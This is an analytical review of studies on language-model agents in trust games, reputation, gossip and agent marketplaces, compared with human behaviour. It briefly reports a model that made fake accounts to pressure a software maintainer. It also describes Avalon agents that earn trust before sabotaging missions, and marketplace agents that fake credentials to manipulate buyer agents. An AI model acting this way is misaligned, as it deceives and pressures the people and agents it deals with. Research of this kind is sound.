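The same study includes a check for generosity. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the antisocial version sent $7.3 of its $10 to an unspecified person and $3.7 to a user of an AI assistant. It sent $9.0 when a device with an equally good record set the amount returned and the other participant kept the rest. A participant benefited in every case, so a lack of generosity can't explain the smaller amounts. The antisocial version seems to have distrusted people, and AI users most of all, even when their records were good.

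### GPT-4 and human investors

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed comparison of language-model agents with people. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and then GPT-4 and several older models played them. The paper compares the results with published human experiments on three influences on trust: expecting repayment, the size of the risk, and preferring to gamble on a person rather than on pure chance.

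To isolate expected repayment, the researchers used the dictator game, which is the same as the trust game except that the recipient can't send anything back. To isolate the preference for people, they offered a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of winning more, with either another player or a lottery deciding the outcome.

| Measure | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent when the recipient can repay | $6.0 | $6.9 |
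| Sent when the recipient can't repay | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Gambled on another player | 54% | 72% |
| Gambled on a lottery | 29% | 21% |

GPT-4 resembled people in the direction of both effects, and Xie and colleagues conclude that its behaviour was highly aligned with human trust. The sizes of the effects were much less alike. Average investments were close, but people sent $2.4 more when the recipient could repay them, while GPT-4 sent only $0.6 more. About 60% of what people sent in the trust game could therefore be generosity rather than an expectation of return, compared with 91% for GPT-4.

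The risk experiment gave the investor a choice between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that paid $15 if the trustee cooperated and $8 otherwise. An investor who cares only about the average payoff should gamble if the chance of cooperation is above 2/7, or about 29%. GPT-4's personas gambled more often as the chance rose, and the rates at which they gambled were closer to human rates than any other model's. Some smaller models, such as Vicuna-13b, barely responded to the odds.

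Xie and colleagues also had pairs of agents play repeatedly and looked for three patterns common in human play. Trustees usually return more than the investor sent, the share they return is fairly stable, and the amounts don't fluctuate much from round to round. GPT-4 showed each pattern in at least 87.5% of its 16 groups. But agents can produce these patterns without responding to each other. An investor that sent $5 every round and a trustee that always returned half would fit all three.

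The amounts also depended on who the trustee was. GPT-4 sent women $0.55 more than usual and men $0.21 less. This $0.76 gap is larger than the extra $0.6 GPT-4 sent when the recipient could repay it. Most models sent more to humans than to other language-model agents. Instructions not to trust worked more reliably than instructions to trust.

The personas wrote down their beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. One with a "strong belief in the goodness of humanity" sent all $10, while an analyst who knew nothing about the other player sent $5. Xie and colleagues treat this match between reasons and amounts as evidence that the agents weren't sending money at random. Long and Teplica object that a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts. The match is also easy to produce, because a model that has just written warmly about human goodness is likely to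 continue with a generous number.

### What later studies found

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard without personas, using the versions publicly available around the end of 2023. They compared the models with 82 women who had played the same games in an earlier experiment. In a single round, the women and all three models sent about half of their points, but as trustees the models returned 23% to 32% of everything they held, while the women returned 17%.

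The bigger difference appeared when the same partners played six rounds. The table shows how much a player's share changed, in percentage points, when its partner had been 10 points more generous.

| Player | Change in the share sent by investors | Change in the share returned by trustees |
|---|---|---|
| People | +14.3 | +3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Bard | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude | −2.3 | +1.0 |

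People rewarded generous partners, but these models hardly did, and Claude's investors did slightly the opposite. This casts doubt on how much Xie and colleagues' stable patterns revealed about GPT-4. It also matters for reputation, which depends on agents responding to how others behave. However, in the repeated games, Ou and colleagues had each model produce both players' moves for five games in a single answer, which weakens this evidence. A model that plays one role at a time might respond more to its partner.

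Ou and colleagues also told the models to play as selfish people. A purely selfish investor in a single round sends nothing, but Claude sent 20%, ChatGPT-4 23% and Bard 49%. Prompting a model to be selfish may therefore produce much less selfishness than the theory assumes.

The close match in average investment hasn't held for newer models. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found trust scores from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human investors usually send about 50%, and trustees return about 37% of the tripled amount. Xie and colleagues had found that larger, more capable models were more like people, but in Affonso's data the company that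 made a model predicts its trust better than its size or reasoning ability does.

Some studies ask a model to play many different people, which requires it to apply its beliefs about them consistently. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three open models how traits such as age or openness affect the amount people send, then had the models play 50 personas with those traits. When asked for amounts in dollars, all three models attributed a share of the variation to openness that was 54 to 56 percentage points higher than the share it explained in their role-play.

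Mannekote and colleagues then put beliefs in the prompt for the models to follow. Reminding the two Llama models of their own stated beliefs made their play more consistent with those beliefs, but it made Gemma 2's play less consistent. When the prompt contained slightly altered beliefs, none of the three models followed them well. A researcher who wants to simulate a population in which, for example, older people are more trusting can't assume that describing that pattern in the prompt will produce it.

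### Investing when agents can gossip

Zhu and colleagues ran a repeated trust game with and without public messages from both players. The table shows the share of its resources the average investor risked and the share of the tripled amount trustees returned, with standard errors in percentage points over five runs.

| Model | Invested, no gossip | Invested, gossip | Returned, no gossip | Returned, gossip |
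|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 70% ± 19 | 0% | 47% ± 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% ± 1 | 47% ± 3 | 67% ± 3 | 77% ± 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 20% ± 7 | 42% ± 18 | 13% ± 6 | 45% ± 5 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 32% ± 14 | 0% | 25% ± 11 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 19% ± 3 | 24% ± 8 | 27% ± 5 | 30% ± 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% ± 1 | 15% ± 15 | 0% | 6% ± 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% ± 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
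| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gossip had the clearest effect on DeepSeek Reasoner, whose investors risked nothing without it and 70% of their resources with it. At a return of 47%, each unit invested brought back about 1.4, so trusting was profitable. But the error of 19 points is large. For five runs to vary that much around an average of 70%, investors in at least one run must have risked about a quarter or less.

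The other models' results are less encouraging. Kimi-K2 cooperated 73% of the time in the donation game with gossip but never invested anything here. Qwen3 invested 15% on average, but its standard error was also 15%, which is possible with five runs only if four had no investment. Investors in the remaining run therefore risked about 75%.

GPT-4o mini's investment rose by 8 points, about two and a half times the combined standard error, so gossip probably had a small effect. But its trustees returned 67% even without gossip, so each unit invested brought back about two units. A self-interested investor who expected this would have invested everything, yet GPT-4o mini's investors invested 39%. They seem to have predicted poorly how much their own copies would return, or else they chose a moderate amount by default.

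Investment is also a less pure measure of trust when agents can gossip. Because the trustee will report on the investor, an investor may risk money to earn praise even if it expects little back from this trustee. Zhu and colleagues could separate the two motives by letting only investors post. Trustees would still have a reason to be honest, but investors could no longer earn a good reputation by investing.

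With gossip, GPT-4o mini's investors sent close to the human average of about 50%, but its trustees returned roughly twice the usual human share. DeepSeek Reasoner's investors sent more than people usually do, and its trustees returned somewhat more. These comparisons are loose because most human results come from games without gossip.

### Do agents gossip more kindly than people?

In RepuNet's energy scenario, where about 90% of the gossip was positive, Ren and colleagues found that the agents others discussed most had better reputations. They contrast this with human gossip, citing a 2004 review. The contrast is weak because they didn't collect gossip from people in the same situation.

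Most residents joined the programme, so the agents may have had little to complain about. Ren and colleagues also measured tone with a sentiment classifier. Language models tend to write politely, and the classifier could count a lukewarm comment in friendly words as praise.

How agents describe bad behaviour is a better test of Ren and colleagues' suggestion that language models lean towards praise. In ALIGN's two-way donation game, reasoning models chose a negative tone for 42.6% of the defections they reported, and chat models for 38.2%. Most messages were therefore neutral or positive, even immediately after a partner had defected. This supports the suggestion, although some of these agents had defected too and may have had little reason to criticise. People might do the same, so a comparison would need human players to choose from the same five tones.

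### How much people respond to reputation

People also respond to reputation, but in a helping game they responded less than most of the agents did. The table compares the simulation results with Engelmann and Fischbacher's results when both players' scores were hidden and when both were visible.

| Players | No reputation system | Reputation system |
|---|---|---|
| People, helping game | 32% | 74% |
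| GPT-4o mini, ALIGN's donation game | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini, ALIGN's donation game | 0% | 98% |
| RepuNet, Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% | 93% |

People helped about a third of the time even when it couldn't improve their reputation, and refused about a quarter of the time even when everyone could see. o4-mini almost never did either. It behaves more like the theory's self-interested player than like a person, so it is useful for testing the theory but a poor substitute for people.

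GPT-4o mini's behaviour looks much closer to that of humans in the left-hand column, but the resemblance may be accidental. The recipient gained two and a half times what the helper gave up in the human experiment and five times in ALIGN, so equal rates of helping don't imply equal willingness to help.

RepuNet's energy scenario is based on a field experiment that could have provided a closer comparison, but Ren and colleagues report the agents' participation without comparing it with the human rates.

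### Matching an average

Suppose that people in an experiment help 37% of the time. A simulation could reproduce this average with agents that each help 37% of the time, or with a population in which 37% of agents always help and the rest never do. A reputation system would be useless in the first population, because an agent's record doesn't help predict what it will do next, but very valuable in the second, where the record predicts it perfectly.

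Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a version of this problem. They copied a large human experiment in which people on a network repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. One network was a grid, and in the other, players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

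| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The model reproduced the general course of human cooperation, which fell early and then levelled off. But in three of the four settings its agents were much more alike than people were. They also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Varying the randomness of the model's answers didn't make the agents more diverse. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random improved the fit in some respects, but the remaining agents still followed different rules from people.

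Even the agreement on averages deserves caution. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the grid and kept Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human average. Choosing the best of nine makes some agreement likely even if none of the models works like a person. The same applies to trust, where Affonso's 25 models cover such a wide range that a researcher looking for one that invests like people would probably find it.

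Predicting the effect of a change is a harder test for a simulation. Giving people new neighbours every round lowered their cooperation by about 8 points on both networks. The same change lowered Llama 4's cooperation by 5 points on the grid but raised it by 5 on the uneven network. The simulated curves for the fixed networks come from a single run, so the reversal could be chance, but anyone relying on the simulation of the uneven network would have predicted the wrong effect.

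The model's training data may also include descriptions of the experiment it is supposed to reproduce. Xie and colleagues used human results published between 1995 and 2012, long before GPT-4 existed, and researchers have run thousands of trust games since 1995. The model could match the human averages by recalling published results, without any human-like process, and Barrie and Törnberg showed that such recall is hard to rule out. Recall would help least in simulating new experiments, for which researchers most need accurate predictions.

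### When simulated people are useful

The best argument for these simulations is that they can help researchers without being accurate in every respect. A team with ten ideas for a gossip experiment could simulate all ten cheaply and run the two most promising with people. If the simulation is wrong, the team will have chosen its experiments badly, but it won't have drawn a false conclusion about people. GPT-4 got the direction of Xie and colleagues' effects right, and direction is often enough for choosing what to test. Simulations also allow comparisons that are impossible with people, such as replaying the same history with one message changed.

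*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* goes further and explores using the most human-like model in place of a large population of participants. Changes in that model's expectations might then indicate how the public's judgements would change. This use needs much stronger evidence, because nobody would be checking the answer against people. A model's expectations can match people's at present and still change for different reasons than people's do.

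When researchers study language-model agents for their own sake, for example to find out whether the agents will cooperate with each other, it doesn't matter whether the agents resemble people. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* argues that this research should move beyond games designed around the constraints of human experiments and study more significant economic cooperation among AI agents.

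To test claims about people, researchers could publish a simulation's predictions before running a new human experiment. They might repeat Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game with a larger benefit, and predict how often donors with hidden and visible scores will help, how much individuals will differ, and how strongly donors will respond to a recipient's record. The predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that people will behave as they did in the original experiment, because otherwise the simulation has added nothing to what the earlier study showed.

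## Applying the results to newer models, markets and open networks

Newer models have overtaken all those tested in the three main studies. RepuNet used GPT-4o mini, the donor game used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, and ALIGN used eight models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The studies also took place in small, closed groups whose rules the experimenters controlled. Anyone applying the results to agents that now deal with strangers has to assume that the results hold for newer models and in different settings.

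### What has held for newer models

De Melo and colleagues compare model generations most directly, running the same 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma on older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). The newer models cooperated 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with partners described as competitive. The averages for the older models, which include some human players, were 59% and 33%. Newer models therefore still respond to a partner's reputation, roughly as much as older ones did.

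The newer models respond much more to what a partner does than to its label. They cooperated 91% of the time with a program that played generously and 18% with one that played extortionately. The experimenters assigned the label, and the partner stayed the same for all 20 rounds, so an agent soon had better evidence from its own experience. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether reputation sustains cooperation among strangers.

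De Melo and colleagues also tried a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones always did. Some of the strange choices in earlier studies may therefore have come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

*SODE* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents try to build a reputation, because it compares cooperation with and without a public record of each agent's actions. On the study's measure, the record increased cooperation by 0.116 for reasoning models and 0.039 for models that don't reason at length. This fits ALIGN's finding that reasoning models are more sensitive to the prospect of a reputation. But *SODE*'s reasoning models already cooperated 60% of the time without reputational cues, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner started from zero in ALIGN's donation game.

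A model's baseline cooperation rate can change greatly from one version to the next. The table shows the rates Affonso reports for successive models in two product lines, in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Product line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 39% | GPT-5 Mini: 6% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 29% | Gemini 3 Flash: 57% |

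Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI models, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Between Mini models, the fall is eightfold, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Even so, a researcher who reran RepuNet on GPT-5 Mini would start with a much less cooperative model than the original. Zúñiga Bolívar had models write strategies in advance and found a lean towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer model and prompt, so the fall isn't general.

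Newer models also differ in how they play when they know which round is last. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round against generous partners, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round if its generous partner also had a good reputation, so it doesn't defect in every game with a known last round.

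ALIGN's most capable models almost never helped in a finite game, but they were prompted to be selfish and advised to use backward induction. Affonso's sample prompt contains only the rules, the history and a request for a choice. So we can't tell whether Claude would still cooperate in the last round if it were told to maximise its own points.

None of these studies reruns ALIGN or RepuNet, and the closest substitutes give discouraging results. Tewolde and colleagues found that records helped newer models much less than repeated play did. Wei and colleagues collected judgements from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that would mostly leave cooperation open to free-riders.

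### ALIGN's market with customer reviews

Zhu and colleagues also tested their agents in a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller chooses high or low quality, and high quality costs 1 point more to produce. The buyer doesn't know the seller's choice when ordering a customised product for 3 points, a standard one for 1, or nothing. The table gives the payoffs.

| Seller's choice | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standard |
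|---|---|---|
| High quality | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Low quality | Seller 3, buyer 0 | Seller 1, buyer 1 |

The seller makes 1 point more by supplying low quality, whatever the buyer orders. A buyer should order a customised product only if it thinks the chance of high quality is above 50%. Selfish agents without reviews should therefore end up with low-quality standard products and 1 point each, although high-quality customised products would give the seller 2 points and the buyer 3.

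Reviews can make high quality profitable if later buyers act on them. A seller earns 2 points more from a customised order than from a standard one. If a review affects only the next sale, high quality is worthwhile when a good review makes a customised order at least 50 percentage points more likely than a bad one. The equivalent figure in the donation game is 20 percentage points, so reputation has to influence decisions more strongly in this market.

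| Model | High quality, no reviews | High quality, reviews | Customised, no reviews | Customised, reviews | Seller's points, no reviews | Seller's points, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 11% | 99% | 8% | 95% | 1.06 | 1.91 |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% | 27% | 72% | 0.72 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 67% | 1% | 62% | 0.81 | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 17% | 71% | 19% | 46% | 1.13 | 1.22 |
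| Kimi-K2 | 26% | 99% | 15% | 38% | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 80% | 1% | 35% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 35% | 19% | 20% | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 1.06 | 0.87 |

The market with DeepSeek Reasoner agents came close to the best outcome for both buyers and sellers. Reviews changed what the sellers made and what the buyers ordered, as we would expect if sellers care about their reputation and buyers trust the reviews.

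o4-mini's sellers mostly made high-quality products even when their prompts said that no message would follow. This cost them an average of 0.82 points a sale, and the same model never helped anyone in the donation game without gossip. Its apparently strict self-interest there evidently doesn't carry over to a story about selling goods. Reviews hardly changed its sellers' behaviour, but they told buyers that the products were good, and customised orders rose from 27% to 72%. Reputation can therefore be useful as information even when it has no effect on the conduct of the agent that has it.

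Kimi-K2's sellers had the opposite problem, because buyers didn't reward them for a good reputation. With reviews, 99% of their products were high quality, but buyers ordered the customised version only 38% of the time, even though the standard one earned them a point less. If every buyer orders something, a seller's average income is 1 point, plus twice the share of customised orders, minus the share of high-quality products. For Kimi-K2 that gives 0.77, almost exactly what its sellers earned.

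Sellers run by four of the eight models earned less with reviews than without them, although only GPT-4o mini's drop is clearly larger than the variation between runs. GPT-4o mini was the most willing to help in the donation game without gossip, but it made the fewest high-quality products in the market with reviews. A model's cooperation in one of these games does not reliably predict how it will trade.

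The simulated market leaves out much of what makes reviews unreliable. The program tells each buyer the product's true quality before the buyer writes a review, so buyers can't honestly disagree about it. If buyers relied only on the latest review when ordering, high quality would stop being worthwhile for sellers once about a quarter of reviews were wrong. Sellers also can't pay for reviews. If they could, a seller would do better to cheat whenever a false good review cost less than the 1 point that high quality costs.

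Nobody enters or leaves the market, so a seller can't cheat its customers and disappear. A newcomer also couldn't offer a discount to attract its first reviews, because prices are fixed. Each seller meets each buyer once and can make at most six sales.

It is also unclear whether a seller can lose customers because of bad reviews. Zhu and colleagues write that buyers select their sellers, but according to the prompts, the program matches them. Under those rules, a seller with a bad reputation still meets a buyer every round, and the buyer gains a point even from a low-quality standard product. Bad reviews would hurt sellers more if buyers could choose someone else.

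### Reputation in repeated games of Avalon

Agents can also form reputations without a review system. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone votes on it, and an evil player on the team can sabotage the mission.

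The same five agents played 50 games in a row. After each game, the program revealed everyone's role and asked each agent for observations about the others, which that agent could read in later games. By game 20, Alice and Diana had received the largest number of favourable descriptions, and Bob and Eve the smallest. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together filled 150 places on approved teams, compared with 103 for Bob and Eve.

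That difference of 46% comes from one run and compares two players with two others. The agents also probably relied too much on reputation. The program assigned roles at random in every game, so Alice's past loyalty was no evidence of whether she was evil this time, although it might help others recognise how she behaves when she is evil. Bob warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

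Remembering earlier games may still have helped the good side. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 games when agents had memories and 48 when they didn't, a difference that could be chance.

Some evil players let early missions succeed to gain trust, then sabotaged later ones. This happened in 9 of the 12 games in which the model reasoned at medium or high effort. At low effort, it happened in none of the six comparison games but in 27 of 76 other five-player games. If agents that reason more do this more often, a good early record is weaker evidence of their intentions.

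### False credentials in a simulated marketplace

Businesses also make claims about their own reputations. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers built to study this and other problems. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. In some runs, one business either advertised false credentials, such as a Michelin Guide listing, or made up reviews and claimed 50,000 satisfied customers.

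False prestige had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it. GPT-4o, the open model GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model were much more vulnerable. This suggests that stronger models are harder to fool this way, at least among models from 2025 and earlier.

The experiment didn't include businesses with true credentials, so it can't show whether Sonnet 4.5 detected the lies or ignored all such claims. A buyer that ignores every claim about reputation is safe from false ones, but it gives businesses no reason to earn a good reputation. The agents also couldn't check the claims against past purchases, because Bansal and colleagues studied a static market in which nobody learned from earlier transactions.

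A preference for early offers could also make reputation almost worthless. When several businesses made offers, every model chose the first one it received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A business selling to such models should spend its money on replying faster. An assistant would have to wait for several offers and compare the businesses' records to reward quality.

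### A live reputation registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, where anyone can look up an agent and leave feedback about it. Its designers launched it on Ethereum in January 2026 so that agents could judge strangers before doing business with them. By mid-May, the registry had more than 170,000 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback across three blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the activity behind these totals, which only count entries.

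| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
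| Median cost of leaving feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and hardly any feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening another account.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. Two strangers might have withdrawn money from the same exchange, so a shared source doesn't prove coordination. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, one after another, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

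The scores are also very easy to change. The registry summarises ratings with a simple average, and a single rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Even if each rating were capped at 100, an agent with five ratings averaging 80 could raise its average to 90 by adding five ratings of 100, for between one and two cents on Base.

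Xiong and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost money by trusting these scores, or how often agents consult them. The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace. The planned registry for independent checks of agents' work was not yet running on the main networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also leaves out this registry because it held too little to analyse.

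Among other changes, Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting the influence of each funding source and requiring proof of a transaction. A median would stop one absurd rating from ruining an agent's score. Proof of a transaction is a weaker defence, because an owner could pay its own agent from another account, get the money back and leave a review, losing only the transaction fees.

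### What changes outside the laboratory

In the simulations, each name belongs to one agent for the whole game. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a dishonest operator could acquire one with a good record. Agents may also create identities themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model had made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

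Even an honest operator can replace the model behind an agent while keeping the agent's name. If the operator upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the agent's cooperation rate in Affonso's games would fall from 50% to 6%, but the agent would keep its old record. Registries could start a new record whenever the model changes, though frequent upgrades would leave many agents with hardly any history.

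Real conduct is also harder to observe than a donation. An ALIGN recipient knows at once how many points it received, but a customer may discover a fault in an agent's code months later. This delay weakens the agent's incentive to behave well. With b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, helping stops being worthwhile if the reward for a good report takes more than 15 rounds to arrive.

A longer record doesn't necessarily help, even if it fits in the prompt. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see one past round, but 25% when it could see 80. Three other open models cooperated almost all the time at every history length. An agent that works well in a short trial might therefore behave quite differently after months of history.

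A record is most useful when past and future tasks are alike. In ALIGN's donation game, an agent always gives up 1 point to help, but an agent in a real market might complete a hundred $1 jobs honestly and then cheat on one worth $1,000. Its record would be accurate but still mislead the last customer. ERC-8004 also makes records harder to compare by letting reviewers use any scale. On Ethereum, half of the ratings labelled "review" were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

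A simulated agent loses its own points when others stop trusting it, whereas a deployed agent's owner loses the business. The agent's behaviour may not change until the owner rewrites its prompt or replaces the model. Reputation could still improve conduct by leading owners to make these changes, even if the agents had no self-interest, but the effect would depend on how easily owners could abandon a name with a bad reputation and start again.

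A company that runs a marketplace could meet more of these conditions than an open registry. It could verify who owns each agent, hold payments until the customer accepts the work, and take reviews only from customers who paid. Those reviews would resemble Vallinder and Hughes's centrally supplied records more than ALIGN's gossip. Central access to such records may be easier to make reliable than gossip, although Zhu and colleagues treat it as unrealistic.
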